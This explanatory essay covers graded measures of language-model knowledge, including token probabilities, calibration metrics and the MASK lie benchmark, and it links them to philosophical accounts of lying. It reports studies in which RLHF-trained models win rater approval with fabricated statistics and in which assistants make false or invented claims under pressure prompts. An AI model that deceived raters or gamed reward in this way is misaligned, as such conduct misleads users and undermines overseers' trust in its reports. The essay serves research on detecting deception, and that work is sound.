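# Token probabilities and self-assessed confidence as graded measures of what a language model knows

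## Why separating deception from error needs a measure of knowledge

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some of its answers to questions are false. Sometimes the model doesn't know the right answer. In other cases it gives the right answer when asked plainly but a wrong one when the situation rewards it, which looks much more like lying. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of what the model knows that is separate from what it says. One family of measures uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers and the confidence it reports in its own answers.

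An answer reproduced in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty of separating deception from error. The question came with a long passage about open-access journals and asked what a redirection of funds would do. Option A was an overall improvement in the publications, and option B was more money for publishers. The model wrongly chose B and supported it with quotations full of economic figures, including an estimate that open access would add $25.8 million a year to Australia's GDP. Wen and colleagues class this statistical evidence as fabricated. The human rater, who had three minutes, wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

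If the model had learned from the passage that A was right but argued for B because arguments with numbers score well, its answer was a lie. If nothing in its input or training favoured A, choosing B was an honest error, meaning a false statement made by a model that had no better information. The rater sees the same words in both cases, so a more careful rater could find out that B was false but not whether the model had lied or made an honest error.

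A definition of lying that leaves out knowledge can count ignorance as lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the rate of hallucination (a model's plausible falsehoods) as one minus the probability of a true answer. It defines the rate of lying the same way, but for prompts that give the model a reason to lie. The surrounding text limits lying to questions whose true answer the model knows. Without that limit, a model that knew none of the answers would have a lying rate of 100% even if it had never lied.

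### How preference training can reward a false answer

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, and the result is a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A tuned model is one that has had any of this later training. Preference training is the part of this later training that pushes the model toward answers that human raters, or a reward model imitating them, score highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters score or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores.

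Wen and colleagues separate three quantities in this process. R* is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, R^human is the verdict of a real rater with limited time, and R^train is the reward model's imitation of that verdict. Training optimizes only R^train. If raters tend to approve long, assertive answers, the reward model learns to favor them too, and the language model learns to give such answers whether or not they are correct. None of the three quantities depends on what the model knows, so a mistake and a lie earn the same reward if they look equally good.

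In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF on questions about long passages raised human approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. With the reward model built for the task, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model may have been guessing rather than lying. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. In about 86–88% of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model saw none of the passage. Without the necessary text, a model can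 only guess and make the guess sound good. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers. On this evidence, most of the approved falsehoods were probably guesses, but supporting a guess with an invented quotation is not fully honest either, which is one reason to treat insincerity as a matter of degree.

When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, used a newer model and made some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three original set-ups, without human raters. The newer model also showed no sign of gaming the reward when they cut the passages again, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with another version of the critique, Wen's team said that truncation is common in popular training software and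 that real raters cannot check long documents either. They may well be right, but the original study measured approval and correctness, neither of which can show whether the model knew its answers were wrong.

Honest errors can arise without raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, which is good evidence that it didn't know. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a particular one often enough cannot work it out. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training often fails to stop this guessing, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong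 answer or "I don't know", so a guess never lowers the score. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that a model knows the answer.

### The MASK procedure

Repeated questioning is also the basis of the standard yes-or-no test for lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. It builds intent into the scenarios instead of measuring it, by giving the model a reason to mislead someone.

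Of the 1,500 examples, 1,000 are public. Each centres on one proposition known to be true or false, such as the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For most types of example, the test runs as follows.

1. The tester sends a pressure prompt, which puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, for instance as a family's public representative. The reply contains the asserted claim.
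2. Outside that scenario, the tester puts a neutral query about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two further questions approach the fact indirectly.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and extracts the position it commits to. A hedge such as "some people say" counts as no position.
4. A program compares the results. If the asserted claim and the belief differ, the label is "lie". If the model avoided taking a position under pressure, the label is "evasion". If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the label is "no belief", and the example cannot count as a lie.

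The lie label does not depend on whether the proposition is true. If a model wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5% but asserts under pressure that it was above, this test counts the assertion as a lie even though it is true. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic pipeline on 86.4% of them, so roughly one label in seven is open to dispute.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies this contradiction test to a new coding model. Anthropic has used the same test to label part of a collection of about 200,000 examples from eight model families, but does not settle whether a positive result is "lying" or "inconsistency".

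Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that MASK infers a model's belief in one conversation and assumes that the model still holds it in another. Pressure prompts sometimes seem to change the belief. When the researchers told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise and concluded that the prompt had changed its belief. The model may treat other pressure prompts as requests for fiction. MASK can also miss a lie because it checks only one proposition. In one example, a church's AI assistant admitted that staff knew about a rodent problem, but invented the reassurance that the animals were nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK classed the answer as honest because its proposition covered only what the staff knew.

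A graded measure would not solve these problems, but it would address a different weakness. Models range from complete ignorance to firm knowledge, and MASK divides that range at a single point by assigning "no belief" unless all five neutral answers agree. A model that gives the same answer four times out of five is therefore grouped with models that know nothing. Chance also affects the classification. If the five answers were independent draws, a model that favoured one answer with probability 0.8 would pass about one time in three, and would then count as believing it just as fully as a model at 0.99.

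These cases are common enough to change the scores. For a closer analysis of 510 MASK tasks, Meta's team had to drop 123, almost a quarter, because the model lacked consistent knowledge. On the full benchmark, the plain honesty score counts every such case as honest and is 52.6% when the judge reads only the final answers. The normalized score, on which the team bases its discussion, leaves those cases out and is 44.8%. Ignorance therefore raises the plain score. The original 2025 runs showed the same pattern: the model that lied least often, a very small one from the Llama family, was also one of the two least accurate. Ren and colleagues saw the problem and offered a corrected score that leaves out examples without a belief, but it still treats all the remaining beliefs as equally strong.

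### Token probability, calibration and discrimination

Asking a language model the same question several times gives a rough estimate of each answer's probability, which can be calculated directly from probabilities the model already computes. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and sampling picks one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the question and the tokens already written. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.72. Longer answers tend to have smaller products because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which gives about 0.85 here.

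Such a number might be read as the model's credence, its degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Whether it can be read that way depends first on calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

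Pretraining gives a reason to expect decent calibration from base models, because it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Kalai and colleagues imagine taking every output whose probability is above some threshold, multiplying those probabilities by a common factor, and rescaling so that the total is still one. If the model gave those outputs too much or too little probability overall, some factor would lower the penalty, so training would not yet have reached its minimum. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up with only a small gap between the probability it gives those outputs and how often they occur. The argument covers one threshold at a time and establishes less than full calibration. It also stops applying once developers train for a different target, and preference training tends to damage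 calibration. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in public reports for nine recent model families.

### A worked example

The usual metrics need only two things for each answer, a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong. Take a model that has answered 200 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
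| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by similar confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, so ECE = ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15, meaning the model's confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average. This average doesn't show that all the error is in the 90% group or, because gaps count as positive in either direction, that the error is overconfidence. ECE also depends on the grouping. If 80 of the 50% answers had been right, separate groups would give an ECE of 0.30, while a single group would give zero, since average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 70%. ECE is also easy to game, since the model in the table is right 55% of the time overall and would get an ECE of zero by attaching 55% to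 every answer.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The squared differences add up to 60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9² + 100 × 0.5² = 0.6 + 32.4 + 25 = 58, and dividing by 200 gives 0.29. More than half of that comes from the 40 confident errors. A model that attached 50% to everything would score 0.25, so these confidence figures are worse than having none. A model scores best by reporting the true frequencies, which makes the Brier score harder to game than ECE. But the score combines calibration and discrimination, so we can't tell from 0.29 alone which of them is at fault.

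AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has 110 right and 90 wrong answers, which makes 9,900 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 60 × 50 = 3,000 pairs, and 60 × 40 + 50 × 50 = 4,900 are ties. AUROC is therefore (3,000 + 2,450) / 9,900, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so this model's confidence barely helps to pick out its errors. AUROC does not depend on the scale of the confidence values. Relabelling every 90% as 60% reduces ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.245 but leaves AUROC unchanged.

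Researchers can reuse AUROC for deception by replacing right and wrong answers with honest errors and deliberate falsehoods, and checking how often a score ranks one kind above the other. Calibration matters there too. Suppose each of the 200 questions had two options, and when the model put 90% on one and 10% on the other, the 10% option was right 40 times in 100. If the model asserts a 10% option to a rater and the claim is false, it looks like a flagrant lie, because the 10% taken at face value means the model considered the claim almost certainly false. But since such options were right 40% of the time, the model's information against the claim was only modestly better than a coin toss.

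## From a yes-or-no deception label to a graded one

On the standard philosophical definition, people lie when they assert something they believe to be false. It is unclear how this definition applies to speakers who are unsure. In Marsili's *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Kermit tells Elmo that there are chocolate cookies in the jar, though his credence that there are is only 0.25. He doesn't fully believe that the jar has no chocolate cookies, so he hasn't lied by the standard definition, yet he said something he thought was probably false. Language models are often in a similar position, because they usually spread their probability over several answers.

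### Lying with a partial belief

One way to cover Kermit is to say that speakers lie whenever they don't believe their own claim. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, objects that this covers too much. A politician who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for might tell a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. He has no belief about the claim either way. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit, and many philosophers keep it apart from lying. (The Bullshit Index, a measure of how loosely a language model's claims follow its beliefs, takes its name from the same idea.)

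A definition of lying that requires the speaker to think the claim is at least probably false is too narrow. Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead, and Niels, whose credence that it is dead is 0.6, says no. If "probably" means 0.75 or more, Niels hasn't lied, even though he thinks his answer is more likely false than true. It is also hard to see why 0.75 should be enough for a lie when 0.7 is not.

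Marsili's own proposal, the comparative insincerity condition, falls between these two. Speakers meet it when they are more confident that their claim is false than that it is true. If b is the speaker's credence in the claim, the condition is 1 − b > b, or b < 0.5, so Kermit (0.25) and Niels (0.4) both lied. Marsili doesn't put much weight on the exact number, since nobody can feel the difference between credences of 0.49 and 0.51, but the speaker has to lean noticeably towards thinking the claim is false.

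The condition still gives a yes-or-no label, but the cases that meet it can also be graded by severity. Marsili argues in *Lying and Certainty* that one claim cannot be more of a lie than another, but that a speaker can be more or less sincere, so some lies breach the norm of sincerity more severely. Someone who asserts a claim at b = 0.05 breaches it more severely than Niels did.

### Damage to the hearer

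Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, instead measures the harm that speakers expect to do to their hearers' beliefs. Rational speakers regard their own credence as the most accurate one available to them, so they expect a hearer whose credence moves away from theirs to become less accurate. Krauss calls this expected loss of accuracy "expected epistemic damage". Under Krauss's worse-off requirement, a statement is a lie only if the expected damage to a hearer who trusted the speaker would be greater than zero.

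The requirement doesn't depend on how high a credence must be to count as belief. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain may not quite believe that it will, but if she says it won't, she still expects to mislead anyone who trusts her. Krauss compares a definition of lying that excludes her statement to a definition of theft that covers only property worth at least $100, even though taking $40 is wrong for the same reason as taking $100.

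Krauss then uses the argument against Marsili. A speaker has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and knows that her hearer's credence is 0.5. She asserts the claim without hedging, the hearer assumes that she is much surer than she is, and the hearer's credence rises to 0.8. She thinks the claim is more likely true than false, so by Marsili's condition she hasn't lied. But she expected to make the hearer's credence less accurate, which Krauss thinks makes her blameworthy in the same way as a liar.

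Krauss doesn't commit to a formula for inaccuracy, but the squared error behind the Brier score shows how the case works. A speaker with credence c expects a hearer with credence q to have a squared error of

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c).

The last term doesn't depend on the hearer, so if the hearer moves from q₀ to q₁, the expected damage is (q₁ − c)² − (q₀ − c)². For the speaker at 0.51, this is 0.29² − 0.01² = 0.084. A speaker at 0.05 who causes the same shift expects damage of 0.75² − 0.45² = 0.36. On this formula, the almost undecided speaker expects to do a little under a quarter of the damage that the confident liar does.

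Marsili replies that intuitions about the 0.51 case are weak and, if anything, suggest that the speaker isn't lying, since she thinks her claim is slightly more likely to be true than false. The comparative condition fits these intuitions well because it makes cases near 0.5 borderline and cases near 0 clear cases of lying. Marsili also argues that a definition of lying should be judged first by whether it picks out the things people call lies, rather than by how well it explains blame, because a definition that misses some lies can't explain what is wrong with all of them.

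Krauss's requirement does miss some lies. Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, describes a speaker who is certain that a claim is false and asserts it to a hearer who is already certain that it is true. The hearer's credence can't rise any further, so there is no expected damage and, by Krauss's requirement, no lie. If the hearer had been only 90% sure, the same assertion could have been a lie. A speaker who is trying to tell the truth can also meet the requirement. Suppose she and her hearer both have a credence of 0.8 in a claim, she asserts it, and the hearer moves to 0.9. By the formula above, she expects damage of 0.01. These cases seem to rule out expected damage as a test for lying, but not as a measure of harm.

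Under Marsili's partial reconciliation, all lies are wrong to the extent that they misrepresent the speaker's credence. Most are also wrong as attempts to deceive, and the blame for the attempt grows with the risk to the hearer. Applying this to a language model and a human rater means measuring both how far the model's assertion is from its credence and how the assertion is likely to affect the rater. The two measurements can easily diverge, since a mild overstatement that the rater trusts can do more damage than a flagrant lie that the rater checks.

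Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried a measure of the second kind on language models in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They had models talk to each other in four roles, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Their "belief misalignment" score is how much farther the listener's beliefs are from the facts after the conversation than before it, divided by the number of things the speaker said. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. The score correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements.

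Unlike Krauss, Abdulhai and colleagues compare the listener's beliefs with the truth rather than with the speaker's credence. This makes little difference in their dialogues, because they gave the speaker the relevant facts. It would matter a great deal on questions a model may be unable to answer, because an honest error that misled the listener would score as badly as a lie. The rest of this section therefore concerns the speaker.

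### A score for insincerity

The simplest graded score is 1 − b, where b is the model's credence in the claim it asserts. Kermit gets 0.75, Niels gets 0.6, and Krauss's speaker gets 0.49. An assertion meets Marsili's condition exactly when its score is above 0.5, so a researcher can still recover a yes-or-no label from the score.

The score 1 − b assumes a flat assertion, but many answers are hedged. Marsili treats insincerity as the gap between the speaker's degree of belief, b, and the degree of belief their words express, e. The gap is e − b, which equals 1 − b when the assertion is flat (e = 1). A model that says "probably B" with b = 0.7 is close to sincere, so a score of 0.3 would overstate its insincerity. The sign of the gap also matters. A speaker with b = 0.75 misstates her belief by 0.25 whether she says "certainly" or "perhaps" (taking "perhaps" to mean 0.5), but people tend to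 find the overstatement more insincere because the understatement can pass for caution.

A harder problem is that b doesn't show where the rest of the model's credence went. Suppose a question has twenty possible answers and a model asserts one of them, which is false, with b = 0.05:

| | Asserted answer (b) | Best rival (r) | Other 18 answers together | 1 − b | r − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows better | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
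| Guessing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first model withheld an answer it strongly favoured, while the second had no better answer to give, although it should have admitted that it didn't know. Both get an insincerity score of 0.95 and meet the comparative condition as written, since each is far more confident that its claim is false than that it is true. Marsili does distinguish guessing from lying, but with the example of a man who declares that it is definitely raining in Madrid when he has no idea, which is a guess between two possibilities. When there are many possibilities, as with the roughly 365 possible answers to the question about Kalai's birthday, even a model's best guess can have a credence far below 0.5.

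The margin r − b, the credence in the best rival minus the credence in the asserted answer, separates the two models. On a yes-or-no question there is only one rival, so r = 1 − b and the margin is 1 − 2b, which is positive exactly when Marsili's condition holds. On a question with many answers, the margin is positive when the model considers another answer more likely than the one it gave. Both scores are worth keeping because 1 − b measures how far the model overclaimed, while r − b shows whether it believed another answer more. Neither score depends on whether the best rival is true. A model that assigns a credence of 0.93 to a wrong answer and asserts a different wrong answer is insincere, but only a model whose favoured rival is correct can be said to have known the truth.

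A claim's best rival has to be measured separately, because credences measured one claim at a time may not add up to one. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The Oslo belief is more fragile, despite the similar credence. They measure a belief's stability as the share of other claims, among those the model doesn't reject, that the model can take as given without losing the belief.

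In 12 models, a belief's probability typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Among beliefs of similar probability, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area. Unstable beliefs are a particular problem for a deception score because a pressure prompt can change the model's belief along with its answer, making the answer false but sincere.

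### What inflated confidence does to the score

So far b has been the model's actual credence. In practice researchers have only a measurement of it, and preference training tends to make such measurements too high. The numbers below are invented to show the effect on four false claims:

| Claim | b | 1 − b | Inflated b | 1 − inflated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
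| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 2.10 | | 1.23 |

Total insincerity falls from the equivalent of 2.1 complete lies to 1.23, a drop of 41%. With Marsili's condition as a yes-or-no test, the number of lies falls from two to one. If the two columns came from the same model before and after preference training, the training would appear to have made the model much more honest, though in this example only the confidence readings changed. The order of the claims is the same in both columns, so a measure of ranking such as AUROC would not change. The shift in confidence does distort totals, results based on fixed thresholds, and comparisons between models.

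Inflated confidence can also make a model look more deceptive than it is. If a question has two options and the model's credence is 0.55 in the true answer and 0.45 in the false one, a model that answers by sampling will give the false answer almost half the time. That false answer is little more than an unlucky guess, and it gets an insincerity score of 0.55 and a margin of 0.10. But if a neutral query overstates the model's confidence in the answer it favours, giving 0.95 for the true answer and 0.05 for the false one, the insincerity score rises to 0.95 and the margin to 0.90, which makes a nearly honest error look like a flagrant lie.

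The direction of the bias therefore depends on where the researcher measures the model's confidence. In the conversation where the model has just made its claim, overconfidence tends to favour that claim and hide deception. In a neutral query, where nothing is at stake, overconfidence favours whichever answer the model rates most likely, and if that answer is true, it exaggerates deception.

### Calibration and fidelity to belief

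Deception is a mismatch between a claim and what the speaker believes. As Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity*, "Sincerity is measured against the mind, not against the world." This is a problem for recalibration, which replaces a model's confidence in a claim with how often claims at that confidence level turn out to be true.

Suppose a model asserts 100 claims, believes each with 0.9 confidence, reports that confidence, and is right about 60. It is badly calibrated, but its reports match its beliefs. Its total insincerity is 100 × (1 − 0.9) = 10. Recalibration replaces every 0.9 with 0.6 and raises the total to 40, so the model scores worse on honesty because it was wrong.

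A model can be well calibrated without reporting its beliefs, for instance by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Researchers who train models to express uncertainty have noted that a model could also become calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person.

So the figures in the table above aren't enough to show which total is correct. If training distorted only the readings, the model's credences are still 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the right total is 2.1. If training actually made the model more confident in its claims, the higher figures are its credences and the right total is 1.23. Calibration data can't be used to tell which happened, because the model would be wrong equally often in both cases.

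"Knowing better" can mean believing that what you assert is false, or having good evidence that it is. In the example that ended the previous section, a model put 10% on options that were right 40% of the time. If 10% was its real credence, asserting such an option was highly insincere, even though the model hardly knew that the option was false. The uncorrected credence, if it is faithful, measures insincerity, while the recalibrated figure is a better guide to how good the model's information was.

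Fidelity is harder to test than calibration because no one can look up a model's beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test it by comparing a model's reports with its decisions. They gave models clinical details about a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same details and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, the decision should add no information about whether the patient has it. If the decision does add information, the model knows more than it reported. They also checked that models made decisions suited to a patient with the condition more often when they reported higher probabilities.

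The reports failed the first check in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's real condition by an average of about 5–6% for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for the weaker Llama-4 Scout. Recalibrated reports also failed, as one would expect if calibration and fidelity are different properties, because adjusting a number to match outcomes adds no information about what led the model to its decision.

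A pass would not have proved that the reports were honest either, which is a serious limitation for work on deception. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and make decisions to match.

### Whether models have credences at all

All of this assumes there is a credence to measure. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This suggests that the model represents something about truth, but not necessarily that it attaches a degree of confidence to each claim. Statistical patterns in language might also explain some abilities that seem to require credences.

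Their other doubt is whether current methods would find credences if they existed. They object to each of the three usual methods:

- **Stated confidence.** The number a model writes is one random draw from several it could have written, so a single report may miss its credence.
- **Repeated questioning.** The spread of answers depends on sampling settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, which makes the output more or less predictable. Keeling and Street accept that sampling from the unaltered distribution removes this distortion, but say that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.
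- **Token probabilities.** These belong to pieces of text, while credences belong to propositions. A model can agree with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and adding these together still leaves the problem of how to combine, say, 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". Rewording the question can also change the figures.

We can test whether a single number per claim predicts what a model does without settling what credences are. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They then inferred one degree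 of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They required that a higher degree of belief always make the corresponding decision more likely, because without a limit like this a single number could be made to fit almost any behaviour.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder also predicted the other answers from a single stated probability, which for the best models kept over 90% of the predictive power above chance. Weaker models did much worse on both tests, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was framed as a bet. Ren and colleagues saw a similar trend in MASK, where larger models more often gave answers consistent enough to count as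 beliefs.

These results remove much of the worry about method. Stated confidence is noisy, but in capable models it measures something that also guides their decisions and persists through a good deal of rewording. Dies and colleagues add some support, since the probabilities they measured needed only small adjustments to be coherent with one another. Their evidence is weaker, though, because they obtained the probabilities by training a classifier on statements labelled true or false, and the labels add information that may not be the model's own.

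Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. A deception score doesn't depend on settling that question. It requires a number that predicts what the model will say and do about the same fact elsewhere, and such a number seems to exist for capable models, at least in decisions like these. But none of the 16 prompts gave the model a reason to mislead anyone, so the results don't show that stated confidence stays informative when the model has such a reason.

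They also found that a model's degree of belief can differ from one conversation to another. They had two models write five passages of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the passages. A neutral query in a new conversation may therefore measure a somewhat different degree of belief from the one behind the original claim. Asking in the original conversation avoids that problem, but the answer is more likely to be biased in favour of what the model has just written.

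## What token probabilities say about what a model knows

The insincerity scores 1 − b and r − b both need probabilities for answers, but a language model computes probabilities only for tokens. Researchers can derive answer probabilities from token probabilities in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about whether a model believed what it wrote.

### From tokens to answers

Multiplying the token probabilities of an answer a to a question q gives P(a | q), the chance that the model will write exactly that string when it samples from its unaltered distribution. The model is usually more likely than this to make the same claim in some form, because other strings have the same meaning.

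Suppose we use a neutral query to ask a model for the capital of Australia, and each word is one token. The model's first word is "Sydney" with probability 0.40, "Canberra" with 0.35 and "It's" with 0.25. After "It's", it writes "Canberra" with probability 0.96 and "Sydney" with 0.04.

| Answer | Probability | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Canberra | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| It's Canberra | 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 | 0.49 |
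| It's Sydney | 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 | 0.10 |

"Sydney" is the most probable single string, but the two Canberra strings have a combined probability of 0.59. Suppose the model later answers "Sydney" to a rater. Comparing single strings gives b = 0.40, r = 0.35 and a margin of −0.05, which wrongly suggests that the model gave its more probable answer. Adding up the phrasings of each answer gives b = 0.41, r = 0.59 and a margin of 0.18, which shows that Canberra was more probable. The other score, 1 − b, only falls from 0.60 to 0.59, because nearly all the probability left out of the single-string comparison belonged to Canberra.

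Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and showed how easily it changes a model's choice. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it favoured "Canada" when they replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A.". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the problem can't change the model's choice if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. The Australian example doesn't meet this condition, because the longer phrasings hold 0.25 and the gap between "Sydney" and "Canberra" is 0.05.

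Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that a rare wording doesn't count against it. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of choosing how a passage continues. The ratio may help to pick an answer, but it can't serve as a credence because it can exceed 1.

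Length normalization, which takes the n-th root of the product for an answer of n tokens, has the same drawback. The normalized values in the table add up to 1.34. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, write that the method has little theoretical justification and amounts to assuming that a model's uncertainty doesn't depend on the length of its answer. In the table, the method happens to put a Canberra string first, because the second word was almost certain once the model had written "It's".

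Normalization can also promote a wrong answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. "Volvo" had a probability of 0.012 and "BMW Group" 0.001. Normalization changed these to 0.110 and 0.114, putting the wrong answer ahead.

### Lettered options

One way to avoid splitting probability among paraphrases is to list the possible answers and have the model reply with a letter, so that a single token represents each answer.

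In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this format on base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including a set designed to elicit wrong answers. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. The prompt had to list the options before the model answered, because otherwise the probability of one correct answer would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

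Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relation between calibration and accuracy across the tasks. Good calibration therefore doesn't mean that a model knows much, because a model that answers a hard set of questions badly can still be well calibrated if it spreads its probability widely enough.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, fell sharply, and the probabilities for that option became badly calibrated. Even the largest model chose the option too rarely, and showing it twenty solved examples didn't help.

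Adding "none of the above" to a list of options requires a model to judge whether any of them is right, as well as compare them with each other. This matters for a deception score because, in an ordinary list, the probability of a letter is at best the model's credence given that one of the options is right. A model with low credence that any of four options is right must still divide its probability among them, so 0.7 on one letter may only mean that the model found the other three less plausible.

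A model may also favour a particular letter or word whatever the question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case in a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and its answer was yes every time, although half of the conclusions were invalid. Changing the order of the options made no difference.

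The model's token probabilities were far more informative than its answers. Villuri and colleagues found that the gap between its scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But the gaps were all on the "YES" side, with an offset of 4.6 standard deviations. Moving the cut-off by an amount fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

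If we read this model's probability of "YES" as its credence, we would conclude that it believed every claim. But the differences in probability between claims were still a good guide to which ones it had reason to doubt. So on yes-or-no questions, it is safer to compare a claim's probability with those of similar claims than to check whether it is above 0.5.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Lettered options don't suit the open questions that people usually ask. For these, Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. It takes three steps:

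1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes this judgment.
3. Add the probabilities within each group to get p(c), the probability of meaning c, and compute the entropy −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

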